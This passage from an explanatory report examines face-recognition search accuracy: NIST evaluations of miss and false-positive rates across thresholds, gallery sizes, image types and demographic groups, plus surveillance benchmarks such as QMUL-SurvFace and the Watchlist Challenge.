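In investigation mode, T is zero, so the FPIR is 100%. The program returns a ranked list of fixed length, and a person checks it. FNIR(12,000,000, 1, 0) is therefore the share of mated searches in which the right person is not first among 12 million. A reviewer might check up to 50 candidates, stopping at the right one. With a good program, that means checking one face in a mated search and 50 in a non-mated search, or about 25 on average if half the searches are mated.

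In identification mode, NIST raises the threshold T until the FPIR falls to a target, such as 0.003 or 0.001. With 331,254 non-mated searches, a target of 0.003 allows 993 false positives and a target of 0.001 allows 331. This mode suits offices that run many searches and have few reviewers.

The same program can have very different miss rates in the two modes. In their 2021 report, Grother and colleagues gave these figures for mugshots searched against 12 million people:

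| Program | Investigation: right person not first | Identification: missed at FPIR 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| NEC-3 | 0.16% | 5.4% |
| DeepGlint-1 | 0.18% | 9.2% |
| CyberLink-3 | 0.20% | 12.4% |
| Microsoft-6 | 0.38% | 14.8% |
| Idemia-7 | 0.44% | 14.0% |
| Kedacom-1 | 0.87% | 13.4% |

NEC's program put the wrong person first in about 250 of the 154,549 mated searches but missed about 8,300 people once the threshold applied. In at least 8,000 searches, it ranked the right person first but with a score below the threshold. The order of the programs also differs between the two modes. Kedacom's made more than twice as many errors as Microsoft's in investigation mode but slightly fewer in identification mode.

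### Why a top-ranked match can still fail

A weak match can rank first in its own search, which is enough for an investigator, and still fall below a threshold that applies to all searches. At an FPIR of 0.001, the right person must score higher than all but 331 of the strangers who ranked first in the non-mated searches.

Ageing produces many such weak matches. To measure the effect, NIST enrolled the oldest photograph of each of about 3.1 million people and searched with nearly 11 million newer ones, taken up to 18 years later. SenseTime-4, from the Chinese company SenseTime, failed to rank the right person first in 0.16% of searches when the photographs were up to two years apart, and in 0.25% when they were 14 to 18 years apart. At an FPIR of 0.001, its miss rate rose from 0.36% to 2.3% over the same range, and Microsoft-6's rose from 1.3% to 11.6%. The right person usually still had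 the highest score, but that score was more often below the threshold.

Grother and colleagues estimated in 2018 that for at least 10% of images, a search often found the right person, but ageing or poor image quality made the score no better than a false positive would get. A human then has to decide whether the match is correct, and NIST's investigation figures don't include reviewers' mistakes.

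### Gallery size

A larger gallery needs a higher threshold, and therefore a lower FMR, to keep the FPIR the same. By the independence formula, an FPIR of 0.003 with 12 million people requires an FMR of 0.003 ÷ 12,000,000, or about 2.5 in 10 billion. An FPIR of 0.001 requires one in 12 billion. The table shows how the miss rates in the 2021 report changed as the gallery grew.

| Gallery | FMR needed for FPIR 0.001 | NEC-3, not first | NEC-3, FPIR 0.001 | SenseTime-4, FPIR 0.001 | Microsoft-6, FPIR 0.001 |
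|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 640,000 | 1 in 640 million | 0.13% | 0.21% | 0.15% | 0.91% |
| 1.6 million | 1 in 1.6 billion | 0.14% | 0.24% | 0.18% | 1.2% |
| 3 million | 1 in 3 billion | 0.15% | 0.28% | 0.21% | 1.6% |
| 6 million | 1 in 6 billion | 0.16% | 0.59% | 0.40% | 3.0% |
| 12 million | 1 in 12 billion | 0.16% | 5.4% | 3.5% | 14.8% |

Without a threshold, gallery size has little effect on the best programs' miss rates. Grother and colleagues found that the miss rate usually follows a power law, a × N^b, where N is the gallery size and b measures how fast the miss rate rises as the gallery grows. For NEC-3 at rank 1, b is 0.079, so doubling the gallery increases the number of misses by about 6%. For Microsoft-6, b is 0.305 and the increase is about 24%.

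With a threshold, the miss rate also rises slowly at first. But at an FPIR of 0.001, it stops following the power law once the gallery exceeds 3 million people, and it increases about ninefold between 6 million and 12 million for both NEC-3 and SenseTime-4.

### Twins, duplicates and the limits of the formula

Grother and colleagues do not know why the power law breaks down, but they suspect that large galleries contain relatives of the people in the non-mated searches. Twins are the extreme case, and NIST tested them separately by adding photographs of one twin from each pair to a gallery of 640,000 mugshots and then searching for the other. In 1,066 searches for identical twins, nearly all the programs' lists had the wrong twin in first place. Most programs also gave very high scores to many same-sex fraternal twins, but they usually rejected opposite-sex twins.

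A rough calculation shows how twins could produce the jump. Suppose that 3% of the people in the non-mated searches are twins, close to the rate among recent US births, and that one in 20 of them has the other twin in the gallery of 12 million. About 500 searches would then have a twin in the gallery. An FPIR of 0.001 allows only 331 false positives, so the threshold must be high enough to reject many of the twins, and a threshold that high also rejects many true matches. In a gallery of 6 million, only about 250 searches would have a twin, so all of them could produce false positives without exceeding the limit. The same would be true at 12 million if the target FPIR were 0.003, which allows 993 false positives.

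The one-in-20 figure is a guess, but the result resembles what NIST measured. With 12 million people enrolled, the miss rates of the two most accurate programs stayed fairly flat as the FPIR fell to about one in 400, and then rose steeply. Lowering the target from 0.003 to 0.001 therefore moves into the steep part of the curve. Ten-fingerprint searches do not have this problem, according to Grother and colleagues.

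Some pairs labelled as different people may also show the same person enrolled under two names. NIST staff took the 1,000 highest-scoring non-mated pairs from each of three programs, 1,839 different pairs in all, and tried to sort them into twins, lookalikes and labelling errors, but found this too difficult to do reliably. They removed only 57 pairs with obvious faults, including tattoos of faces and T-shirts printed with Bob Marley or Che Guevara.

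In all these cases, the formula still gives the FMR that a target FPIR requires, but raising the threshold hardly lowers the FMR once most of the remaining false matches are twins and duplicates. A developer who measures the FMR on a small collection without twins cannot detect this limit.

The formula fails more completely for programs that do not compare the probe with every person in the gallery. Search times can help identify these programs. On one processor core, SenseTime-4 took 2.5 seconds to search 1.6 million people and 19.7 seconds to search 12 million, as expected if it made every comparison. Innovatrics-6 took nine milliseconds for each search, so it must use an index or a tree to look at only part of the gallery.

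This changes both error rates. If the search never reaches the right person's part of the index, the program misses that person however well the two photographs match. And the false positives no longer come from N independent chances, so multiplying an FMR by N does not predict the FPIR. Some developers also rescale the scores to the size of the gallery, so that the same threshold gives roughly the same FPIR at any size. The system's owner then does not have to raise the threshold as the gallery grows, but the system still misses more matches, because rescaling lowers the scores of true matches along with false ones.

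### Progress since 2013, and a change in the photographs

The largest gains came when developers replaced older methods with deep neural networks. In 2018, Grother and colleagues exactly repeated a 2013 test on a gallery of 1.6 million. The best program's rate of failing to rank the right person first fell about 18-fold, from 4.1% of searches to 0.23%. At an FPIR of 0.001, the best miss rate fell about sixfold, from 9.7% to 1.6%. With the threshold applied to a gallery of 12 million people in 2018, the lowest miss rate among three leading programs was still 10.7%.

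Comparing the 2018 and 2021 reports requires care because NIST changed the test photographs in between. Its staff had examined 600 pairs of photographs labelled as the same person for which one or both of the two leading programs failed to list the right person among the first 50 candidates. About 15% of the pairs showed two different people, and in about 30% one photograph was of a tattoo of a face. No program could match these, so even a perfect one would have missed about 0.18% of searches. Another 35% included a side view. In March 2020 NIST removed many of the side views, tattoos and other unsuitable pictures, and every program's miss rate fell.

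Microsoft-4, a program that did not change, shows the effect. It failed to rank the right person first among 12 million in 0.45% of searches in the 2018 report and 0.28% in the 2021 report. Its miss rate at an FPIR of 0.001 fell proportionally much less, from 15.8% to 15.1%. As with MegaFace, bad photographs had distorted the rank-1 rate far more than the rate with a threshold.

Cleaning the data also reversed a finding about how to build a gallery. In 2018, Microsoft-4 had a rank-1 error rate of 0.19% when NIST enrolled all of a person's earlier photographs and 0.45% when it enrolled only a recent one. After the unsuitable pictures were removed, enrolling only the recent photograph was more accurate. The extra photographs had probably helped mainly when the single one was a tattoo or a side view.

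The fairest comparison therefore uses the 2021 figures for old and new programs alike:

| Mugshot gallery | SIAT-1 (2018), missed at FPIR 0.001 | SenseTime-4 (2020), missed at FPIR 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 million | 1.8% | 0.18% |
| 12 million | 10.4% | 3.5% |

In about two years, the miss rate fell tenfold for the smaller gallery and threefold for the larger one. SIAT-1 had the lowest miss rate of the three programs that Grother and colleagues picked out in 2018 for the larger gallery.

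In July 2024, Biometric Update's *NIST facial recognition evaluations showcase accuracy gains, new developers* described further overall improvement in NIST's results, with mostly the same companies at the top. That month, ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* put NEC's miss rate at 0.15% at a fixed false-positive rate. Assuming an FPIR of 0.001 in both cases, that is only slightly better than SenseTime's 0.18% of 2021 if the gallery held 1.6 million people, but less than a twentieth of the 3.5% if it held 12 million.

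Companies usually advertise their rank in the test. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August 2026 that it ranked first in every mugshot identification test, including the one with the largest gallery. The American company ROC (2025) announced that it was the top Western vendor in investigative search with border and kiosk photographs and a gallery of 1.6 million. A rank shows that a program beat its competitors, but not how many people it missed. A company that leads in investigation mode also may not lead when a threshold is applied.

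### What the photographs leave untested

Mugshots are among the easiest photographs to search. An officer takes them at close range, with the person facing the camera in a room set up for the purpose. Results on the other photographs show how quickly accuracy falls under worse conditions. These are the miss rates from 2021, with 1.6 million people in the gallery:

| Photograph searched | Non-mated searches | SenseTime-4, not first | SenseTime-4, FPIR 0.001 | NEC-3, not first | NEC-3, FPIR 0.001 |
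|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mugshot | 331,254 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Border lane | 80,000 | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Police webcam | 331,254 | 0.7% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| Kiosk | 21,016 | 8.4% | 11.3% | 12.0% | 66.8% |
| Side view | 100,000 | 7.2% | 22.9% | 35.2% | 82.4% |

The two programs are equally good on mugshots, but NEC-3 misses six times as many people on kiosk photographs when a threshold is applied. A buyer could not have predicted this from the mugshot results. Paravision-7, another strong program on mugshots, ranked the right person first in 90% of kiosk searches but found nobody at an FPIR of 0.001. The kiosk test allows only 21 false positives at that setting. If slightly more than 21 non-mated searches return a stranger with a score as high as the best true matches, no threshold can meet the target and still let true matches through.

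Real databases also contain more faulty records than NIST's cleaned one. Grother and colleagues list photographs that show no face or several people, files that will not open, and pictures turned on their side. They recommend adding the share of such records to every miss rate in the report.

The scoring also does not fully account for people who do not want the system to find them. NIST gives a program credit for returning nobody when it cannot process a stranger's photograph. Grother and colleagues consider this right for a door that opens to staff, but wrong for visa fraud checks, where an applicant may submit a poor photograph on purpose. They argue that an operator running those checks should investigate an unreadable photograph as if the system had raised an alarm.

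The 2021 report includes no photographs from street cameras and no faces cropped from surveillance-style video. The 2018 report included about 90,000 such faces, compared with 26.6 million police portraits. NIST has evaluated recognition in video separately.

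## The Watchlist Challenge and QMUL-SurvFace: searches with surveillance images

The Watchlist Challenge and QMUL-SurvFace are academic tests that use photographs taken at a distance of people who were not posing, a kind that NIST's 2021 report left out. Both include searches for people who are not enrolled and apply a threshold. Identification rates in both tests are far below those for mugshots. In the NIST test, the best program missed about 0.2% of people in mugshot searches at an FPIR of 0.1%, with 1.6 million people enrolled.

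### QMUL-SurvFace

Cheng, Zhu and Gong (2018), in *Surveillance Face Recognition Challenge*, built the QMUL-SurvFace test from 17 existing collections of surveillance images made for tracking people across cameras. They ran a face detector over the images and kept 463,507 faces of 15,573 people. The average face is 24 pixels high and 20 wide, while many recognition networks take images of 112 by 112 pixels. The detector found a face in only 53% of the pictures, so the test leaves out faces whose images were too poor to detect.

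The gallery for the open-set test contained half of the images of each of 3,000 people. The remaining 182,323 test images were the probes. By subtraction, about 60,000 of these searches are mated and 122,000 non-mated. A mated search succeeded if the right person was among the top 20 candidates and met the threshold, which is more lenient than requiring the right person to be at rank 1.

CentreFace, the best of five networks, found 27.3% of people at an FPIR of 30%, 13.8% at 10% and 3.1% at 1%. In a closed-set test with a larger gallery of 5,319 people, it listed the right person among the top 20 in 61.1% of searches. When Cheng and colleagues trained CentreFace solely on web photographs of celebrities, it found only 0.2% of people at an FPIR of 1%.

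To measure the effect of image quality, the QMUL-SurvFace paper compares a smaller version of its test with one on UCCS, a set of high-resolution photographs taken with a long lens on a Colorado campus. Each test used 545 people for training, 100 in the gallery and 545 as probes.

| Network | UCCS, FPIR 10% | UCCS, FPIR 1% | SurvFace, FPIR 10% | SurvFace, FPIR 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CentreFace | 90.4% | 80.7% | 35.0% | 13.0% |
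| FaceNet | 83.6% | 66.3% | 40.5% | 16.0% |
| SphereFace | 58.0% | 26.8% | 49.0% | 20.0% |
| DeepID2 | 48.3% | 10.0% | 22.0% | 4.6% |

Every network did worse on the small, blurred faces. Image quality is probably only part of the reason, because one camera in one place took all the UCCS pictures, while the SurvFace pictures come from many cameras in several countries and vary more in angle and light. UCCS is itself harder than Labeled Faces in the Wild, whose photographs are mostly sharp and close to frontal. In the tests by Vareto and colleagues, ArcFace found 70.1% of people on UCCS at an FPIR of 1%, compared with over 99% on Labeled Faces in the Wild.

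Cheng and colleagues also tried sharpening the low-resolution images with software, but this did not improve recognition. On UCCS, searches with poor probes gave about the same rates whether the gallery photographs were good or poor.

The gap remains in networks newer than those of 2018. *FaceMoE* (Narayan and Patel, 2026) tested a network whose parts specialise in different regions of the face, using surveillance video of only 202 people for both the gallery and the probes. The network ranked the right person first in 44.8% of searches and found 14.9% at an FPIR of 1%, the best result among the methods they compared.

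### The Watchlist Challenge

In *Watchlist Challenge*, Kasım, Boult and colleagues (2024) reported the third round of a competition that uses UCCS. The organisers put 1,000 people on a watchlist, with ten face images each. They gave entrants a validation set of 7,584 labelled photographs and a test set of 20,534 unlabelled ones. The test photographs contain 31,512 faces of people on the watchlist and 25,856 faces of others. Most of the people in these photographs did not know a camera was recording them, and some pictures show snow, rain or strong shadows.

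Entrants had to find the faces as well as recognise them. These are the identification rates of five of the ten programs, at four levels of false positives per image (FPIPI), the challenge's own error measure:

| Program | FPIPI 0.001 | FPIPI 0.01 | FPIPI 0.1 | FPIPI 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaFace | 11.1% | 31.6% | 74.3% | 92.1% |
| MEL | 12.0% | 32.6% | 74.6% | 88.6% |
| Dermalog F3Y640L | 16.4% | 37.0% | 72.3% | 79.0% |
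| MagFace (organisers' baseline) | 7.2% | 31.4% | 62.3% | 70.9% |
| JointFaceDetectID | 5.2% | 22.8% | 48.8% | 61.8% |

The program from Dermalog, a German company, discards faces with too many hidden features. This probably helps at strict settings, since a discarded face cannot cause a false positive, but it also limits the program's identification rate to about 79%, however low the threshold.

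### False positives per image

A face detector sometimes takes a patch of background for a face and passes it on to the search. Kasım and colleagues count a false positive whenever an unknown person or one of these patches reaches the threshold for anybody on the watchlist. They then divide by the number of photographs:

FPIPI(T) = unknown faces and non-faces that return anyone at or above T ÷ all photographs

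Unlike the FPIR, the FPIPI can exceed 1. At its loosest setting, the baseline program had an FPIPI of 25.63, or about 526,000 false positives in 20,534 photographs. Since the photographs contain only 25,856 unknown faces, at least 95% of those false positives were background.

An FPIPI of 0.01 allows 205 false positives in the whole test. If all of them were unknown faces, they would be 0.8% of the unknown faces, which is close to an FPIR of 1%. But the baseline ran about 526,000 non-mated searches, including background patches, and 205 is 0.04% of those. Dermalog's program had about 16,700 false positives at its loosest setting, and 205 is 1.2% of those. The same FPIPI can therefore correspond to error rates per search that differ about thirtyfold.

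The relation between FPIR and FPIPI also depends on the number of people in view. An FPIR of 1% gives an FPIPI of about 0.03 with three strangers in each photograph and 0.5 with 50. FPIPI may be more useful to an operator who wants to know how many false alerts a camera will raise, provided the test scenes are as crowded as the real ones.

The results of MEL, the method of Vareto and colleagues, show how misleading a direct comparison would be. MEL found 73.3% of people at an FPIR of 1% on an earlier version of UCCS, but 32.6% at an FPIPI of 0.01 in the challenge. The challenge used different photographs and a different underlying network, and background patches that were easy to reject may have lowered the earlier FPIR.

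### Carrying a threshold from one dataset to another

The organisers chose the thresholds for the rates in the challenge's table using the test photographs themselves, so each program meets the target false-positive rate exactly. An operator cannot guarantee this, because they must set the threshold before the searches begin.

If 15 of the next 500 strangers score above 0.62, the threshold that gave an FPIR of 1% in the earlier worked example, the FPIR in use is 3%. A tester who chose a new threshold on the new searches would again report 1%, with a somewhat lower identification rate, and nobody would see that the old threshold no longer gave 1%.

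Kasım and colleagues therefore also set thresholds on the validation photographs and applied them unchanged to the test photographs. The false-positive rates hardly moved for some programs, but for others they changed enough to affect the result greatly. Similarly, *Regional Complementarity and Learned Weighting for Occluded Face Verification* (2026), a study of partly covered faces, reports that thresholds set for an FMR of 1% on validation data produced significantly more false matches than expected on uncovered faces.

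Shifts are larger when the two datasets have different origins. Apila (2026), in *On the Use of Synthetic Data for Threshold Calibration in Face Recognition*, set thresholds for a small network on one collection of computer-generated faces and applied them to another. The threshold meant to give an FMR of 0.1% gave 2.39%, 24 times the target, and the one meant to give 0.001% gave 0.132%, 132 times the target. The relative error was larger at the stricter target because that threshold depends on the few highest-scoring pairs, which differ most between collections. For a search of 1,000 people, the independence formula gives an FPIR of 1% at the intended FMR of 0.001% and 73% at the measured 0.132%.

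A threshold can also turn out too strict. In *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) chose a threshold of 0.495 on good police portraits, then degraded the probes by shrinking them to 18 by 18 or 14 by 14 pixels and enlarging them again. The gallery held about 13,000 people with two photographs each. The table compares the fixed threshold with one that the researchers reset for each quality level to make the two kinds of error equal.

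| Probe | Fixed threshold: enrolled people accepted | Fixed threshold: strangers accepted | Reset threshold | Reset: enrolled people accepted | Reset: strangers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original portrait | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.495 | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| 18 × 18 pixels | 33.0% | about 0% | 0.373 | 89.5% | 10.8% |
| 14 × 14 pixels | 0.9% | about 0% | 0.322 | 64.4% | 34.9% |

These figures show two effects of poor images. Scores fall for everybody, so a threshold set on good portraits rejects almost all the enrolled people it should find. The images also lose detail that no threshold can restore, so the scores of enrolled people and strangers overlap. Lowering the threshold recovers many enrolled people, but on the smallest faces the software then accepts more than a third of strangers. It also gives the wrong name to some of the enrolled people it accepts.

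### The entry that fell on the test data

JointFaceDetectID, which finds and recognises faces with a single network, did very well on the challenge's validation photographs and much worse on the test photographs. Kasım and colleagues suggest overfitting, meaning that the network had adapted to particular examples and did not carry over to new ones. This is plausible because its developers had trained it further on the gallery and the validation photographs, so its validation score was partly based on pictures it had already seen.

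Another possible explanation is that the validation faces resemble the gallery images more than the test faces do. Most validation faces come from the same sequences as the gallery images, so a person often has the same clothes, light and weather in both. The organisers took the test faces from other sequences where they could. A network that relied on those shared conditions would be less accurate on the test set even if it had not been trained on the validation set.

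A drifting threshold cannot explain the drop, because the organisers computed each dataset's curve with its own thresholds. The face detector cannot explain it either, because it found 98.8% of the known faces in the test set. The change of sequences affected every entrant, yet most scored about the same on both sets, which makes overfitting a more likely explanation. But other entrants had also trained on validation photographs without a similar drop. Separating the causes would require retraining the network without the validation set.

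### Training software to reject strangers

Face-recognition networks usually learn by sorting photographs into a fixed list of people, with no option for someone who is not on it. In *Toward Open-Set Face Recognition*, Günther, Cruz and Rudd (2017) argued that putting a threshold on scores from such networks was a poor way to reject unknown people. They got better results by estimating the probability that a face belongs to each enrolled person.

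Maximal Entropy Loss (MEL) adds photographs of strangers to the training of a small extra network. Training rewards a confident answer when the person is enrolled and an even spread of probability when the person is a stranger, so that with 1,000 people enrolled each would get 0.1%. On UCCS, at an FPIR of 1%, MEL raised the identification rate from 44.9% to 56.7% with the older VGGFace2 vectors, but only from 70.1% to 73.3% with ArcFace.

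The strangers used in training have to resemble those who will appear in real searches. When Vareto and colleagues used news photographs as the strangers for IJB-C, which has much poorer probes, ArcFace's identification rate at an FPIR of 1% fell from 77.2% to 70.6%. Training with strangers from IJB-C itself improved the results, but the same people served as unknowns in the test, which would rarely happen with a real watchlist.

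The challenge allows a cleaner comparison, because the MEL entry started from AdaFace's vectors. It gained about one percentage point at the two strictest settings and lost 3.5 points at the loosest, although the strangers used in its training came from the same campus. *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (2025) describes a newer method that recognises people by face, body shape and gait, and also uses strangers in training. It divides each batch of training images into a small gallery and a set of probes, some showing people missing from the gallery, and penalises high scores for those people.

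*Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues, 2025) replaces the score threshold with the ranks of the top candidate's other enrolled photographs. These should also be near the top if the match is right, but far down the list if the probe resembles one picture by chance. The method still worked on blurred and low-resolution probes with recent networks but not with the older FaceNet, and it needs four photographs of each enrolled person.

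Pangelinan and colleagues instead ran ten networks and accepted a candidate only if all ten ranked the same person first. On the 14-pixel faces, this accepted 33.0% of enrolled people and 1.6% of strangers, with no adjustment for image quality. On the original portraits, it accepted 6.1% of strangers, far more than the threshold did. The low-quality images were made by degrading portraits of Black men, so they lack the awkward angles and shadows of real footage. The researchers also set the competing thresholds to balance the two errors, not to match the 1.6%, so the experiment doesn't show whether a single network with a strict enough threshold would have found as many people.

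## The NIST study of demographic differences: one threshold, unequal false-positive rates

An FPIR of 1% is an average over all the strangers in a test. If the software confuses people in some groups more easily than in others, the rate can be far above 1% for one group and far below it for another. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, measured these differences by sex, age, and race or country of birth. They tested 189 programs from 99 developers. Theirs was the first such study to cover one-to-many search as well as single comparisons.

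NIST used 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people from four US government collections: mugshots, portraits from applications for immigration benefits, visa photographs, and pictures from border inspection lanes. The first three mostly follow photographic standards, but the border pictures don't because officers take them quickly and in poor light. The mugshot records include each person's race, while the others include only country of birth. For those, NIST used only 24 countries that have had little long-distance immigration, where country of birth is a reasonable stand-in for ethnicity. The study used no web photographs or surveillance video.

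### Single comparisons

In one test, Grother and colleagues compared 442,019 portraits of immigration applicants with 441,517 portraits of other applicants, or 195 billion pairs of different people. They applied one threshold to every group, as nearly all real systems do. False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. They were highest for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for people born in Eastern Europe, but several programs from Chinese developers had low rates on East Asian faces. Women had two to five times as many false matches as men, and children and the elderly had more than middle-aged adults.

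Miss rates varied much less than false-positive rates, usually by less than a factor of three. The table shows results for one program, from Imperial College London, comparing mugshots at a single threshold. Each false match is between two people of the same sex and race.

| Group | Different people matched (FMR) | Same person missed |
|---|---|---|
| American Indian women | 1 in 2,000 | 1.70% |
| American Indian men | 1 in 4,000 | 1.21% |
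| Asian women | 1 in 25,000 | 1.43% |
| Asian men | 1 in 63,000 | 0.51% |
| Black women | 1 in 40,000 | 0.36% |
| Black men | 1 in 100,000 or lower | 0.21% |
| White women | 1 in 100,000 or lower | 0.77% |
| White men | 1 in 100,000 or lower | 0.62% |

The false match rates differ at least fiftyfold and the miss rates about eightfold, which is a wide spread for misses in this study. Black women had at least 2.5 times as many false matches as white women but fewer than half as many misses. Someone looking only at the last column would conclude that the program worked better for black women.

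Grother and colleagues found a related fault in most academic studies, which compare groups by their miss rates at a fixed false-positive rate. These studies give each group its own threshold, which makes the false-positive rates equal by construction and hides the largest difference between the groups. According to Biometric Update's *Practical problems in biometric fairness, coming ISO standard explored in EAB webinar*, Tiago de Freitas Pereira of the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland made the same objection to comparisons of the area under the error curve. An identification rate at an FPIR of 1%, computed separately for men and women, has this defect too, because it uses two thresholds where the real system has one.

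The FMR also depends on how the tester pairs strangers. An earlier US government study, which Grother and colleagues cite, found that the FMR was about 100 times higher when the two strangers shared age, sex and race than when they were paired at random. An impostor who steals a passport will probably choose one belonging to someone like himself, so random pairing gives too low a rate.

The differences persist. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, a set of slides last updated in December 2025, reports results for an Innovatrics program at a threshold meant to produce an FMR of about one in 33,000. The FMR was about one in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35 and one in 72 for Nigerian women over 65.

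### The one-to-many experiments

The 2019 team designed three search experiments with mugshots of people aged 20 to 40, and an annex, NIST's *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019), describes the design. Each gallery holds equal numbers of people from two groups that differ in only one recorded characteristic.

| Groups compared | Gallery | Mated searches | Non-mated searches |
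|---|---|---|---|
| Black men and white men | 800,000 of each | 100,000 of each | 100,000 of each |
| White women and white men | 800,000 of each | 100,000 of each | 100,000 of each |
| Black women and black men | 500,000 of each | 97,000 of each | 100,000 of each |

The probe in a mated search comes from a different calendar year than the enrolled photograph and is at most five years newer. NIST chose white men as an arbitrary baseline, set thresholds that gave them an FPIR of 0.003, 0.03 or 0.3, and applied the same thresholds to everybody. Many of the charts add a fourth threshold, for an FPIR of 0.0003. At an FPIR of 0.003, searches for 300 of the 100,000 white men not in the gallery return a false positive. If nearly all of those false positives are matches to the 800,000 white men enrolled, the FMR among white men is about one in 270 million.

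With many programs, the FPIR for black women was about ten times that for black men at the same threshold. An FPIR of 0.003 would produce 300 false positives in 100,000 searches, and a rate ten times as high would produce 3,000. In mated searches, black men had lower miss rates than white men with most programs, generally by much less than a factor of two. Women usually had higher miss rates than men. Grother and colleagues suggest that some of the misses for black women may occur because strangers in the gallery score high enough to push the right person out of first place.

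A few programs, from Idemia, NEC, Aware, Toshiba, Tevian and RealNetworks, showed almost no difference in FPIR between groups. The NEC program, NEC-3, also had among the lowest miss rates on mugshots in the NIST results already described, so a program can be highly accurate and have similar false-positive rates across groups. With Idemia-5, the typical scores of the top 50 strangers in non-mated searches were much the same for Asian, black and white men and women, in galleries of both 1.6 million and 12 million people. With NtechLab-6, those scores differed visibly by group.

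The same programs also kept roughly the same FPIR at any gallery size, which suggests that they are among those that rescale their scores. One way to do this is to compare a probe with all the enrolled strangers. If it scores fairly high against thousands of them, the software has trouble telling faces of that kind apart, and the program can lower all of the probe's scores before applying the threshold. A program that compares only two photographs lacks this information, which may be why differences that appear in a developer's one-to-one program can be missing from its search program.

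In investigation mode the FPIR is 100% for every group, so any difference in false positives depends on the human reviewer. If the screen displays the scores, a reviewer will see higher scores beside wrong candidates for some groups than for others. Grother and colleagues did not test reviewers. They cite a study that found little sign that scores influenced fingerprint examiners, but found that examiners were more likely to miss a true match far down the list.

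### How one threshold produces unequal rates

A modest difference in scores can cause a large difference in false positives, because thresholds sit at the extreme high end of the scores for pairs of different people. Suppose these scores follow a bell curve of the same width in two groups, with the second group's curve half a standard deviation higher. At a threshold where the first group's FMR is one in 100, the second group has 3.4 times as many false matches. The ratio rises to about ten where the first group's FMR is one in a million, and to about 19 where it is one in a billion. Real scores do not follow a bell curve exactly that far out, but stricter thresholds generally widen the ratio between the groups, and larger galleries need stricter thresholds.

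Suppose the FMR is one in a million for the first group and ten in a million for the second, the gallery holds 10,000 people from each group, and people from different groups never match. The formula from the first section gives an FPIR of 1.0% for the first group and 9.5% for the second. If the operator runs 1,000 non-mated searches for each group, about 10 searches in the first group and 95 in the second will return false positives. The operator would then report an overall FPIR of 5.3% (105 in 2,000), which applies to neither group.

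The average also depends on each group's share of the searches. If the second group accounts for only a tenth of them, the overall FPIR falls to 1.8%, although each member of that group still faces a 9.5% chance of a false positive. Raising the threshold until the average meets the target does not remove the disparity. If the operator sets the overall FPIR to 1% with equal numbers of searches, and the tenfold gap in FMR persists, the FPIR will be about 0.18% for the first group and 1.8% for the second.

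The first group's low false-positive rate comes with more misses. At a given threshold, a group whose scores are generally higher, for both true pairs and pairs of strangers, has more false positives and fewer misses. The black and white women in the table above fit this pattern. American Indians had more errors of both kinds, so a simple shift in scores cannot be the whole explanation.

### Photographs and misses

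A miss happens when the software scores two photographs of one person as too different to match. Lighting, head angle and blur can all cause this. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a web page with results for each program, describes how these factors can affect one group more than another. A camera may underexpose dark skin or overexpose fair skin, and a camera at a fixed height photographs very tall and very short people at an angle.

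The 2019 results fit this account. On mugshots, which police take with lighting intended to suit all skin tones, black people had the lowest miss rates. On the hurried border pictures, people born in Africa and the Caribbean had the highest miss rates. When Grother and colleagues compared good application portraits with each other, misses were so rare that differences between groups were hard to measure. They caution that the mugshot result might have another cause, since the time between a person's two photographs strongly affects misses and may have differed by race.

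Better photographs reduce false positives much less, because these occur when the software rates two different people as similar. The hundredfold differences between countries came from the good portraits. NIST attributes them to developers training their programs on photographs of too few kinds of people and not training them to equalise false-positive rates. The best evidence for this is the Chinese programs, which were presumably trained on many more East Asian faces. This evidence is indirect because the 2019 team trained no programs itself and allowed that some other feature of a developer's work might be responsible.

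NIST's tests may have contributed to the unequal false-positive rates. They rank developers by overall miss rate, which gives developers little reason to make false-positive rates equal across groups. Grother and colleagues acknowledged this in 2019 and planned to publish results that would push developers towards equal rates.

Critics have argued that NIST's photographs are too good to represent real use. NIST replies that high false-positive rates can occur even with good photographs. Poor images may widen or narrow the gap between groups, depending on the program, and researchers have not fully measured this effect. So even if a program's results on portraits are known, the size of its gap on street-camera images remains uncertain.

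### Who is in the gallery

In a search, the number of people in the gallery who resemble the probe matters as much as the program's tendency to confuse them. NIST extends the formula to several groups. Let n₁, n₂ and so on be the numbers of enrolled people from each group, and let FMR(i, j) be the rate at which a person from group i falsely matches one from group j. The FPIR for group i is then:

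FPIR(i) = 1 − (1 − FMR(i, 1))^n₁ × (1 − FMR(i, 2))^n₂ × …

For small rates this is close to n₁ × FMR(i, 1) + n₂ × FMR(i, 2) + …, so each enrolled group adds its own share of the risk. False matches occur mostly within groups. In NIST's current test, they are usually 10 to 100 times rarer between people of different sex or region of birth. NIST chose regions that lie far apart, so the difference may be smaller in a city with a mixed population.

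NIST's own example has a gallery of 20,000 women and 80,000 men, an FMR of one in 100,000 among women and one in 10 million among men, and no false matches between women and men. The other rows of this table apply the same FMRs to different galleries of 100,000 people.

| Women in gallery | Men in gallery | FPIR for women | FPIR for men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 50,000 | 39% | 0.5% |
| 20,000 | 80,000 | 18% | 0.8% |
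| 1,000 | 99,000 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

In NIST's example, women are a fifth of the gallery but account for about 96% of the false positives when equal numbers of men and women are searched for. In the last row, men and women have equal false-positive rates, although the program is 100 times more likely to confuse two women than two men. An operator who measured only the FPIR on that gallery would think the program worked equally well for both, and would not expect the rate for women to rise after more women were enrolled.

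A program with the same FMR for two groups can also produce different FPIRs for them. Suppose the FMR is one in a million for both groups, and a watchlist holds 9,000 people from one group and 1,000 from the other. Innocent people from the first group then face an FPIR of 0.9%, and those from the second 0.1%. The whole difference comes from who was put on the list.

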